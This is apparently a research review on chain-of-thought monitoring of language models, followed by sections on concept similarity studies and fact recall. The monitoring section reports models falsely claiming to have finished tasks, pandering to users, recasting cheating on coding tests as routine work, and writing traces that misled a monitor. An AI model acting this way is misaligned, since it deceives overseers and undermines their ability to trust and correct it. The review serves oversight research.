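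Monitorability scores generally rose with the length of the trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models at equal levels of capability, using a family whose pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, varied a hundredfold in computing power. The results suggest that a developer could often get traces that are easier to monitor by running a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a large model with little. Doing so takes more computation and sacrifices a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model departed clearly from the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

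Some behaviour was hard to detect even from the trace. OpenAI reports very low scores on the Scruples evaluation, in which the model judges whether the person telling an anecdote behaved badly. The intervention presents the user as that person or adds the user's verdict, and the monitor has to tell whether the model was pandering to the user. In the Flaky-tools evaluation, the model lacks the tools or information to finish a task and may claim to have finished it anyway. Guan and colleagues found that some traces gave no sign of this lie, and they think this is because such a lie takes no reasoning.

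The comparison between developers is less reliable than the comparison between traces and actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative traces of the models tested, though its actions were relatively informative. But every monitor was an OpenAI model, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such monitors may interpret the style of other OpenAI models more easily.

### Why hard tasks leave evidence

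A simple lie may leave no evidence in a model's trace, but Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require planning and reasoning that a model could not manage without the trace. Their argument relies on the text serving as a transformer's working memory.

A transformer with 100 layers can do at most about 100 steps that each depend on the one before, until it outputs a token. To solve a problem that needs 1,000 such steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the trace has to carry information about the computation.

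Even when a trace contains the information, a reader may not understand it. Traces are readable because models learn from human writing, but Guan and colleagues note that further training could favour a more compressed language. The argument also doesn't cover problems short enough for a model to solve within its layers. Researchers therefore track how much a model can do without a trace and how far it can alter its trace when instructed. Both measures are proxies because they track conditions under which traces could become uninformative, not whether traces already are.

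### Solving problems without a trace

Models have recently become much better at doing tasks without a reasoning trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when researchers prevent it from reasoning first. These include tasks that demand an immediate number, where the model cannot move its reasoning into the reply. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold, measured by the time a person would need. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning.

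When Astra is free to reason, its traces also support worse predictions than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. In three evaluations, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. For those tasks, getting Astra to write longer traces would probably restore most of the lost information.

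It did not close in two others, including the diagnosis task with the patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but the trace read like an independent case for the diagnosis. Macar and colleagues found the same pattern in traces written under a hint. A longer trace of this kind only gives the monitor more of the argument.

Astra's actions, however, were more informative than Sol's. For example, its final diagnoses more often cited the patient's opinion, so some of the missing evidence appeared in the answer. OpenAI warns against reading too much into other parts of this improvement. In one evaluation, Astra's violations were easier to spot only because it was worse at hiding them. Monitors that saw everything still did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths, so the more informative actions did not make up for the loss.

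### Altering a trace on instruction

Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its trace. The usual test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary exam or programming problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of traces that comply. Low scores are reassuring because a model that cannot shape its trace when asked is less likely to be able to shape it for a monitor.

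OpenAI and researchers at three universities introduced the test in March 2026, and models scored low on it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the instruction in 0.1% of its traces. Press reports disagree about the highest score. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and says that most models stayed below 10%, while Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives a maximum of 15.4%. According to The Decoder, scores were much higher, 38–69%, when the instruction applied to the final output. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used it, and then used it four more times.

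Six months later, Astra scored far higher. Longer traces are harder to control, so a fair comparison needs traces of similar length. OpenAI reports that, among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. The Decoder quotes 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that figure is for traces of 10,000 characters, perhaps 2,500 tokens, so it is not comparable with these.

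A model can follow instructions about what to write in its trace and still leave the trace informative. When OpenAI had Astra alternate capital and lowercase letters during a physics problem, the trace looked odd but contained the whole calculation. When told to think about anything except the trivia question it was answering, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and still answered correctly. This second trace doesn't show how Astra reached its answer, but the question required only recall, which takes no written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. High controllability can therefore make a trace less informative mainly on tasks the model can already do without one, and there are many more of these tasks for Astra.

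### What training does to the trace

Reinforcement learning should in principle favour informative traces when it rewards only the final answer, because the model gains nothing by hiding its reasoning. Guan and colleagues measured monitorability throughout two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early on and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable drop midway through the Codex run. These changes largely matched changes in the length of the traces. They conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at that scale, but stress that two runs are little evidence.

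The same training could make traces less informative in several ways. A limit or penalty on length encourages the model to compress its reasoning and drop whatever it does not need for the answer. Rewards for how the final answer looks can also affect the trace, since the same model writes both. Rewarding or penalising the content of the trace itself is the most obvious danger. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict, the traces became drastically shorter, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word. When they penalised mentioning three topics, monitorability fell noticeably in only one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect that the topics came up too rarely in training for the penalty to have a larger effect.

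OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally applied this kind of pressure to some models by grading their traces during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* finds most of OpenAI's argument convincing and estimates that its evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

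Astra's results are harder to explain. The Decoder reports that reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten in the March study. During Astra's training, controllability increased. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the difference. It found that controllability rose together with the ability to work without a trace. A simple possible explanation is that a model that needs its trace less has more freedom over what to write there, but the correlation does not establish this.

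OpenAI followed this up in November 2026 with a study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It examined the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. According to the Russian business publication Инк, the researchers found that newer models can increasingly solve complex tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. They attributed the loss of transparency partly to greater capability and partly to architecture, training methods and the effort to save computation.

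Several changes in training and design could affect how much a trace reveals, each in a different way. More pretraining tends to go with larger networks, which do more computation for each token and so may need fewer written steps. An architecture that runs the same layers several times before writing a token would lengthen the chain of hidden steps without lengthening the trace. Reinforcement learning can reward short traces. Training text written by other models may contain traces that are already compressed, or discussions of how developers monitor traces. It is hard to separate these possible mechanisms by comparing successive models, because developers usually change several things at once.

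The study found that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection. The researchers therefore treat controllability as an indirect indicator of risk and say that it does not prove an intention to deceive. Similarly, a model that could answer without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Monitorability therefore still has to be measured directly, and OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now does this both during training and before deployment.

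### When the trace misled the monitor

In one comparison, adding the trace made detection worse. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the runs that contained a violation when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. The figures come from an OpenAI system card, as reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

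This is the opposite of what Guan and colleagues generally found, and it should be treated with caution. Exame notes that OpenAI does not state how many runs it compared or explain why the monitor did worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the sample was tiny, because even with 20 runs in each condition, a gap of 32 points would be a little over twice its standard error. A bigger problem is that the figures cover only missed violations, and the trace may also have prevented false alarms. The true positive rate fell from 0.81 to 0.49, so OpenAI's usual score could have stayed level only if, without the trace, the monitor had raised a false alarm on at least 40% of the harmless runs.

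The trace's justifications may have persuaded the monitor. In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra often described a way of cheating on an impossible coding task as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol more openly called it a way round the rule. Reading the trace can therefore give a monitor a plausible innocent explanation that it would not get from the actions alone.

AISI also raises the possibility that models from the same family share blind spots. It could not easily check this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full traces only with OpenAI's models, a restriction that AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The result shows that a trace can mislead a monitor in at least one setting, but it does not show how common this is or whether another developer's monitor would have made the same mistake. A sensible precaution would be to run one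 monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, and to examine the cases where they disagree.

### Keeping traces informative

A developer can try to train traces to be more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do this by rewarding mutual information, a measure of how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. For a question q, a trace r and an output a,

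I(r; a | q) = H(a | q) − H(a | q, r)

where H is the entropy, or average uncertainty. Suppose a model cheats on a task in half of its runs. Someone who has not read the trace faces one bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated. If each trace settles the matter with 90% confidence, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the traces carry 0.53 bits of information. Training of this kind needs no examples labelled as cheating or honest, since it rewards any connection between the trace and the output.

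Good monitoring requires high mutual information between the trace and the output, since a trace that is statistically unrelated to the output cannot help anyone predict it. High mutual information is not sufficient, because a trace could have it and still be written in a private code that monitors can't read, or state the answer at the end without showing why the model chose it. The method therefore needs a separate check that monitors can read what the traces contain.

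Asking a follow-up question can also provide more information without retraining the model. OpenAI tried this by asking models, after they had answered, questions such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. The original trace stayed in the model's context, and the monitor read the new trace that the model wrote before replying. This improved the monitor's predictions, especially when the original trace was short, and repeating the question improved them further. The replies alone helped less, so the follow-up traces revealed more than the replies did. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Outsiders can't use this method with providers that withhold traces, because those providers will withhold the new trace too.

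Some experimental models go further and reason without text, passing a vector (a list of numbers) from one step to the next where an ordinary model would write a token. A vector can hold much more than a word, and the limit on hidden steps no longer forces the model to write any of its reasoning down. Guan and colleagues treat their results for monitors that saw only actions as a rough guide to how well monitoring would work on such models, and those monitors performed poorly.

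The loss might be smaller than it sounds. In experiments with small models of this kind, researchers have often found that the vectors follow recognisable steps, such as the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem, which can be decoded back into words. This is encouraging for developers, but it may not hold for larger models or harder problems, where nobody knows in advance which steps to look for. Decoding the vectors also requires access to the model's activations, so it doesn't help anyone limited to black-box methods.

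## Recovering the organisation of concepts from similarity judgements

Researchers can use a model's final answers, without a reasoning trace, to study how it organises concepts. The method comes from psychologists, who ask people many simple questions about which things are alike, then work out what arrangement of concepts would account for the answers. Researchers can ask a language model these questions in nearly the same words.

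### From ratings to a map

In the basic version, the researcher chooses a set of items and asks how similar each pair is on a fixed scale. Thirty items make 435 pairs. The ratings fill a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each item. A technique called multidimensional scaling then gives every item a position in space so that similar items lie close together. If δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of items i and j, and xᵢ and xⱼ are their positions, a common form of the technique looks for the positions that minimise

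Σ ( δᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ )²

where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the two points and the sum runs over all pairs.

Suppose a model rates a hammer and a saw as 0.8 similar, and each of them as 0.1 similar to a cobra. Subtracting each rating from 1 gives dissimilarities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which can be drawn exactly as the distances between the corners of a narrow triangle. With hundreds of items, matching every dissimilarity exactly usually takes many dimensions, so researchers look for an arrangement of points in few dimensions that matches them nearly as well. They leave "similar" undefined because they want to find out which properties the model uses to judge similarity.

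### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Numbers make a good test case because there are two obvious ways to compare them. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, point out that a model may treat 911 as a quantity or as a string of digits, depending on the context. They measured distance in both ways. For size they used

d(x, y) = 1 − exp( −|ln x − ln y| )

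with a tiny constant added to each number so that the formula also works for zero. It uses logarithms because people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. For positive numbers it comes to 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. For strings they used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

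Whether 99 is closer to 100 or to 199 depends on which of the two measures is used. By size, it is far closer to 100. Its logarithm differs from that of 100 by 0.01 and from that of 199 by 0.70, which the formula converts to distances of 0.01 and 0.50. As a string, it is closer to 199, because turning 99 into 199 takes one insertion, while turning it into 100 takes three edits.

Marjieh and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. Asking about each pair in both orders took a million questions per model, at a cost of about $160 for Claude. They then tested how much of the variation in the ratings each distance could explain. In some prompts they marked the numbers as integers or as strings, using the notation int() and str() from programming. These are the averages over the six models:

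| How the prompt presents the numbers | Explained by size alone | Explained by spelling alone | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Marked as integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| Marked as strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

With plain numbers, size and spelling together explain 12 percentage points more of the variation in similarity ratings than size alone. The gain is about 21 points when the prompt marks the numbers as strings, and 7 or 8 when it marks them as integers. The context therefore changes how much size and spelling each contribute, but removes neither. Asking GPT-4o how "close" two numbers were, instead of how "similar", also shifted its ratings towards size, though spelling still clearly influenced them.

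The influence of spelling is surprising because each number from 0 to 999 is a single token in these models, so the input does not show that 99 and 199 share digits. The models must have learned from text how these tokens are spelled.

Marjieh and colleagues checked whether the activations of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, contained the same mixture. They fitted two linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, to the activations just before the model gave its rating. The probe trained to predict distance by size had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, and the one trained to predict string distance had a correlation of 0.65. Each probe's output was also correlated with the other distance, at 0.39 for the size probe and 0.53 for the string probe. Both figures are higher than the correlation of 0.27 between the two distances themselves, so the probes did not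 separate them cleanly. This agrees with the behavioural result, although a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

### Choosing the odd one out

A similarity rating of 0.6 has no fixed meaning. The odd-one-out task avoids ratings by showing three items and asking which is least like the other two. Picking the banjo from a lion, a tiger and a banjo implies that the lion and tiger are more like each other than either is like the banjo. One choice provides little information, but millions tightly constrain the items' possible positions relative to one another. Researchers fit preference scales to large numbers of choices in much the same way.

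The fitting method comes from work on people. It gives each object a list of weights, none of them negative, with one weight for each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, xᵢ · xⱼ, which means multiplying the weights dimension by dimension and adding up the results. The probability that k is the odd one out is then

P(k) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [ exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ) ]

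If the lion and tiger have a dot product of 3, and each has a dot product of 0.5 with the banjo, the model should pick the banjo 86% of the time. The researcher fits the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the total weight that pushes most weights to zero. Each object then scores on only a few dimensions, which makes the dimensions easier to name. The fitted weights are called an embedding, and the researcher tests it by predicting choices left out of the fitting.

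*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 1,854 everyday objects, which form 1.06 billion possible triplets. An earlier study had collected 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, and Du's team gave the same triplets to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. GPT-3.5 read the objects' names and definitions, while Gemini and the human participants saw photographs.

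| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted (chance is 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best accuracy that noise allows | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that match a human one, out of 66 | 31 | 42 | |

The second row gives the ceiling on prediction, since no embedding can perfectly predict a respondent who answers the same question differently on different occasions. The ceiling for GPT-3.5 is oddly low, because its temperature of 0.01 should have made its repeated answers almost identical.

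All three embeddings have 66 dimensions because Du and colleagues chose that number to match the human embedding. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for both the models and people, which is more informative than the matching totals. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, with labels such as animals, food or vehicles. A dimension counted as a match if its correlation with a human one was above 0.4. This is a lenient standard, since matching dimensions can share as little as 16% of their variance.

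People also had dimensions for red, white and black, which both models lacked. GPT-3.5 separated vegetables from fruit and livestock from wild animals, whereas people tended to use one broader dimension for each pair. The missing colours in GPT-3.5 may simply reflect its input, since dictionary definitions rarely mention colour. But Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap in a comparison of about 4,400 word meanings.

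### Tversky's objection to spatial models

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity does not behave like distance. Distance is symmetric, yet people tend to say that North Korea resembles China more than China resembles North Korea. Distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two places close to a third cannot be very far apart. But Jamaica resembles Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union because both were communist, while Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. Tversky proposed comparing sets of features instead. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it, and the two items' distinctive features can have different weights, which allows for asymmetry.

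The objection applies most strongly to maps made from ratings. A map can't represent an asymmetry, and researchers often remove any asymmetry in the ratings before fitting the map. Marjieh and colleagues, for example, averaged the ratings from the two orders of each pair. To find out whether a model's judgements are asymmetric, researchers have to compare the two orders in the raw data.

Odd-one-out embeddings avoid part of the problem because they measure similarity with a dot product, which is not a distance. Suppose one dimension stands for the Caribbean and another for communism. Jamaica has the weights (1, 0), Cuba (1, 1) and the Soviet Union (0, 1). Cuba then has a similarity of 1 to both Jamaica and the Soviet Union, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. When no weights are negative, the dot product works much like Tversky's count of shared features, but it is still symmetric.

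Tversky also showed that the similarity of two things depends on what else is presented with them. The odd-one-out task makes some use of this. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together if the third item is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. The embedding can handle this case with fixed similarities, because milk only has to be more like wine than like a tomato. It cannot handle cases in which the third item changes the similarities themselves by changing which features count, if, for example, the presence of two red things makes colour matter more.

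### Different tasks, different structures

If a model has one stable organisation of concepts, different tasks should recover roughly the same structure. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. They estimated the structure in three ways, from people and from OpenAI's GPT-3:

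- Feature lists. GPT-3 listed the features of each item, which gave 580 features in all, and then answered yes or no for every combination of item and feature. Items with similar answers counted as similar.
- Triplets. GPT-3 chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- Pairwise ratings. GPT-3 rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

They turned each set of answers into a three-dimensional map, then rotated, shifted and scaled the maps to fit each other as closely as possible. The human maps agreed well, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other judgements from Americans. The maps from feature lists and triplets shared 96% of their variation, those from feature lists and ratings 84%, and those from triplets and ratings 72%. GPT-3's map from pairwise ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of its other two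 maps.

The title of the paper puts this more strongly than the numbers do. GPT-3's feature lists and triplets shared 72% of their variation, which equals the lowest of the human figures. Most of the incoherence therefore comes from the ratings, and noise may be part of the reason. The human ratings were pooled from ten people, which averages out a lot of individual error. Noise lowers the agreement between two measurements even when both reflect the same structure. Du and colleagues correct for this when they compare models with people:

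corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where reliability is the correlation between two halves of the same data. Suppose two tasks measure exactly the same structure with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The observed correlation would be only √0.45, or about 0.67, and one set of similarities would account for 45% of the variation in the other. A result below one half is thus compatible with a single underlying structure if one of the tasks is noisy enough.

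The triplet map predicted 78% of GPT-3's held-out choices, but a map that showed only the division between reptiles and tools could do almost as well. In about 52% of random triplets from this set, one option belongs to the same category as the target word and the other doesn't. If GPT-3 always chose the option from the same category, the simpler map would get all of those right and half of the rest, for a total of 76%. The human map's 75% could have the same explanation. A map can therefore predict held-out triplets well even if its arrangement within each category is unreliable, and Suresh and colleagues found that GPT-3's triplets and its feature lists gave very different arrangements within each category.

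Nobody appears to have repeated the three-task comparison on current models. The closest recent evidence comes from *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), which gave two tasks to eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the forced-choice task, the model picked the two words most closely related to a cue word from 16 candidates. In free association, it listed five words in response to the cue. The experiment used 5,000 common nouns and ran more than 17.5 million trials. Two cue words counted as similar if they drew similar responses.

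Schiekiera and colleagues compared both sets of similarities with those in the models' activations. The choice of task still mattered a great deal, with a mean correlation of 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, an older method that derives a fixed list of numbers for each word from large amounts of text, reached 0.20 without any data from the model. They attribute the weaker result for free association to responses scattering over an open vocabulary, so that two cues seldom draw the same words. This explanation suggests that tasks can disagree because one of them is a poor measure, even if the model's concepts are stable.

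### Whether the structure belongs to the model

Suresh and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-3's results. They suggest that the model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers, because a transformer computes the representation of a word from the surrounding text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide white-box evidence against this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They showed LLaMA3-70B between 1 and 120 descriptions paired with their words, then had it produce the word for another description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The similarities between concepts in the model's activations after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. So the structure was quite stable when the examples changed. But the task stayed the same, so the experiment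 doesn't show whether the structure would also survive a change of task.

Even a stable structure may contain little that is specific to one model. For each of eight models, Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the similarities in the activations of the other seven. This average correlated at 0.74 with the similarities in the model's own activations, compared with 0.43 for the model's own forced choices. Adding the forced choices to a prediction that already used the other models and two older word-embedding methods raised the explained variation by only about two percentage points. Much of the structure recovered from similarity judgements is probably common to any model trained on a large amount of text.

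Models can also differ because some do the task better than others. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 triplet judgements on 128 objects from each of 77 open-weight models. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, had embeddings significantly closer to the human one than models without this training, whereas the number of parameters had little influence. Instruction tuning may have changed how these models organise concepts, or it may just have made them better at answering the question. A model that often doesn't answer the question asked makes noisy choices, which produce a poor embedding.

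A related difficulty is that similarity judgements depend on how the question is worded. Ku and colleagues recommend psychologists' distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, which also depends on factors such as wording. A model can know both the size and the spelling of 99, so asking it how similar two numbers are measures how it weighs the two kinds of knowledge under that wording. People also have to decide what "similar" means. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives a few examples in which people match "cat" with "meow", by association, and models match it with "rat", by type, but cautions that the examples are too few for a firm conclusion.

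A good test of a recovered structure is whether it predicts behaviour in a task that wasn't used to find it. Marjieh and colleagues ran such a task. They told each model that it needed a compound at a certain concentration, for example 785 parts per million, and asked it to choose between two test tubes, for example 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 is more similar to 785 as a string. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. The second figure is close to what guessing would produce, so it may reflect confusion more than a preference for similar strings.

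The other models made fewer of these mistakes, and their similarity ratings did not predict how often they made them. Spelling alone explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings of plain numbers and about 11% for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet GPT-4o chose the wrong tube in 0.02% of the three-digit cases, compared with 11% for Llama-3.1-70B.

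## Separating what a model stores from what it can recall

The gap between what a model can do and what it answers also appears with single facts. The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a model names a different band when asked who played its first gig there, it may never have stored this fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Encoding refers to whether a fact is in the model's parameters, and recall to whether the model can produce it in response to a given question. Ordinary accuracy scores count both failures as wrong answers, but the remedies differ. A missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while a failed recall might need only a different prompt.

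Researchers ask for the same fact under different conditions to tell whether a model lacks it or fails to recall it. They reword the question, ask it in reverse, allow or forbid a reasoning trace, or sample many answers. If the model answers correctly under any condition and could not easily have guessed, it probably stores the fact. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because the model might have recalled it under a condition nobody tried.

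### Drawing many answers

The standard measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The formula for pass@k is the one given earlier for faithful@k, with correct answers in place of traces that mention a hint. If 2 of 100 samples are correct, a single draw has a 2% chance of being correct. If we draw 50 of the samples, the chance that both correct answers are among the 50 left out is (50 · 49)/(100 · 99), or about 25%, so pass@50 is about 75%.

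Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. A model that picked a birth month at random would have a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in fifty attempts. Studies of recall therefore favour questions with many possible answers, such as who wrote a certain book. Sampling can also miss an answer that the model is able to produce. An answer with a 2% probability per sample is absent from about one in 13 batches of 128 samples.

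### Asking with and without the original context

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. They tested 13 models, drawing eight answers to every question, and defined encoding and knowledge by behaviour alone:

- A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in the original context. It receives the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact. It may not write a trace. More than half of its answers must be correct on at least one of these two tasks.
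- A model knows a fact if it can answer questions about it without the passage. Two questions ask for the entity that comes later in the source text, and two reversed questions ask for the one that comes first. One question of each pair stays close to the source's wording and the other rephrases it. More than half of the answers must be correct on all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without a reasoning trace and 11–12% with one. Model size helped mainly with encoding. Encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), while failed recall made up a growing share of the errors.

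Recall failed most often on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without a reasoning trace, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Limited storage capacity, which earlier researchers usually blamed for errors on rare facts, no longer seems to be the main cause in the strongest models.

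Part of the overall gap between encoding and recall follows from the definitions, because encoding requires only one success out of two, while knowledge requires four out of four. If a model passed each question 93% of the time and its failures were independent, it would count as knowing only 75% of the facts. When only the direct questions counted, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded. The passage may also contain clues to the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers a reader could not guess. The comparison of rare and popular facts is more convincing, because both groups had to meet the same definitions.

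Rewording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. But these tests compared overall score distributions, so a model might still fail on different facts under each wording.

Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurred in training. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could count occurrences directly in *LUMOS* because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the full training text. They asked four-option multiple-choice questions about entities that occurred exactly once in that text. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly and the 32-billion-parameter model 68%, compared with 87% and 92% for frequent entities. Models therefore seem to store some information about an entity quite often after a single mention.

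But a multiple-choice score overstates what a model has stored. Ye and colleagues also asked about events that took place after OLMo 2's release, and removed every question that any of their models had answered correctly without options. The largest model still chose the right option 44% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, presumably because it could rule out some wrong options as implausible.

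### Asking in reverse

A model that has learned a relation in one order often fails to answer when the question starts from the other end, a difficulty researchers call the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two ends does not always give a valid question. For example, every dog is an animal, but not every animal is a dog. Calderon and colleagues therefore used web searches to check that each reversed question had only one answer.

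Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts from direct questions and 74% from reversed ones. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice versions, where nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

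The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. If Oasis is among the options, a model can start from the band and check where it played its first gig, which is the order in which the model learned the fact. The model then doesn't need an association from the club to the band.

Two other papers make this explanation more plausible. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders largely removed the difficulty, and the paper attributes the failures to word order, not to a failure to understand inverse relations. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) used white-box methods to examine models after training that made reversed questions answerable. The representations of the original and reversed facts were still far apart, which suggests that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.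 If models generally do this, some failures on reversed questions result from missing entries after all, which the encoding test would not detect because it checks only the order used in the source. On either explanation, facts stay tied to the form in which the model learned them.

### Letting the model reason first

Writing a trace helped models most where their recall was weakest without one. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones. Among facts that the reasoning models could not recall without a trace, writing one recovered 40–65% of those they had encoded but at most 20% of those they had not. This suggests that a trace mainly helps a model recall stored facts, though a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need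 to infer the answer.

It is surprising that reasoning helps with simple factual questions, which need no chain of steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose reasoning could be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions, nearly all of which required only one fact. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it at high k. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, but there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

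One possible explanation is that extra tokens let the model do more computation, whatever they contain. To test this, the researchers replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy on single answers from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?", accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

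The model might also perform better simply because its reasoning mode is on. As a control, they kept reasoning on but used the filler sentence only once. This gave consistently worse results than the full-length filler, so the number of tokens matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens. Filler had given no benefit in experiments by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, perhaps because their model had not been trained to reason at length.

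The other proposed mechanism is that related facts act as cues. Another language model extracted the facts from each trace, leaving out any statement that revealed the correct answer or the trace's final answer. Given only this list, Gemini 2.5 Flash did considerably better than with filler of similar length, even when reasoning was off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list matched the performance of full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

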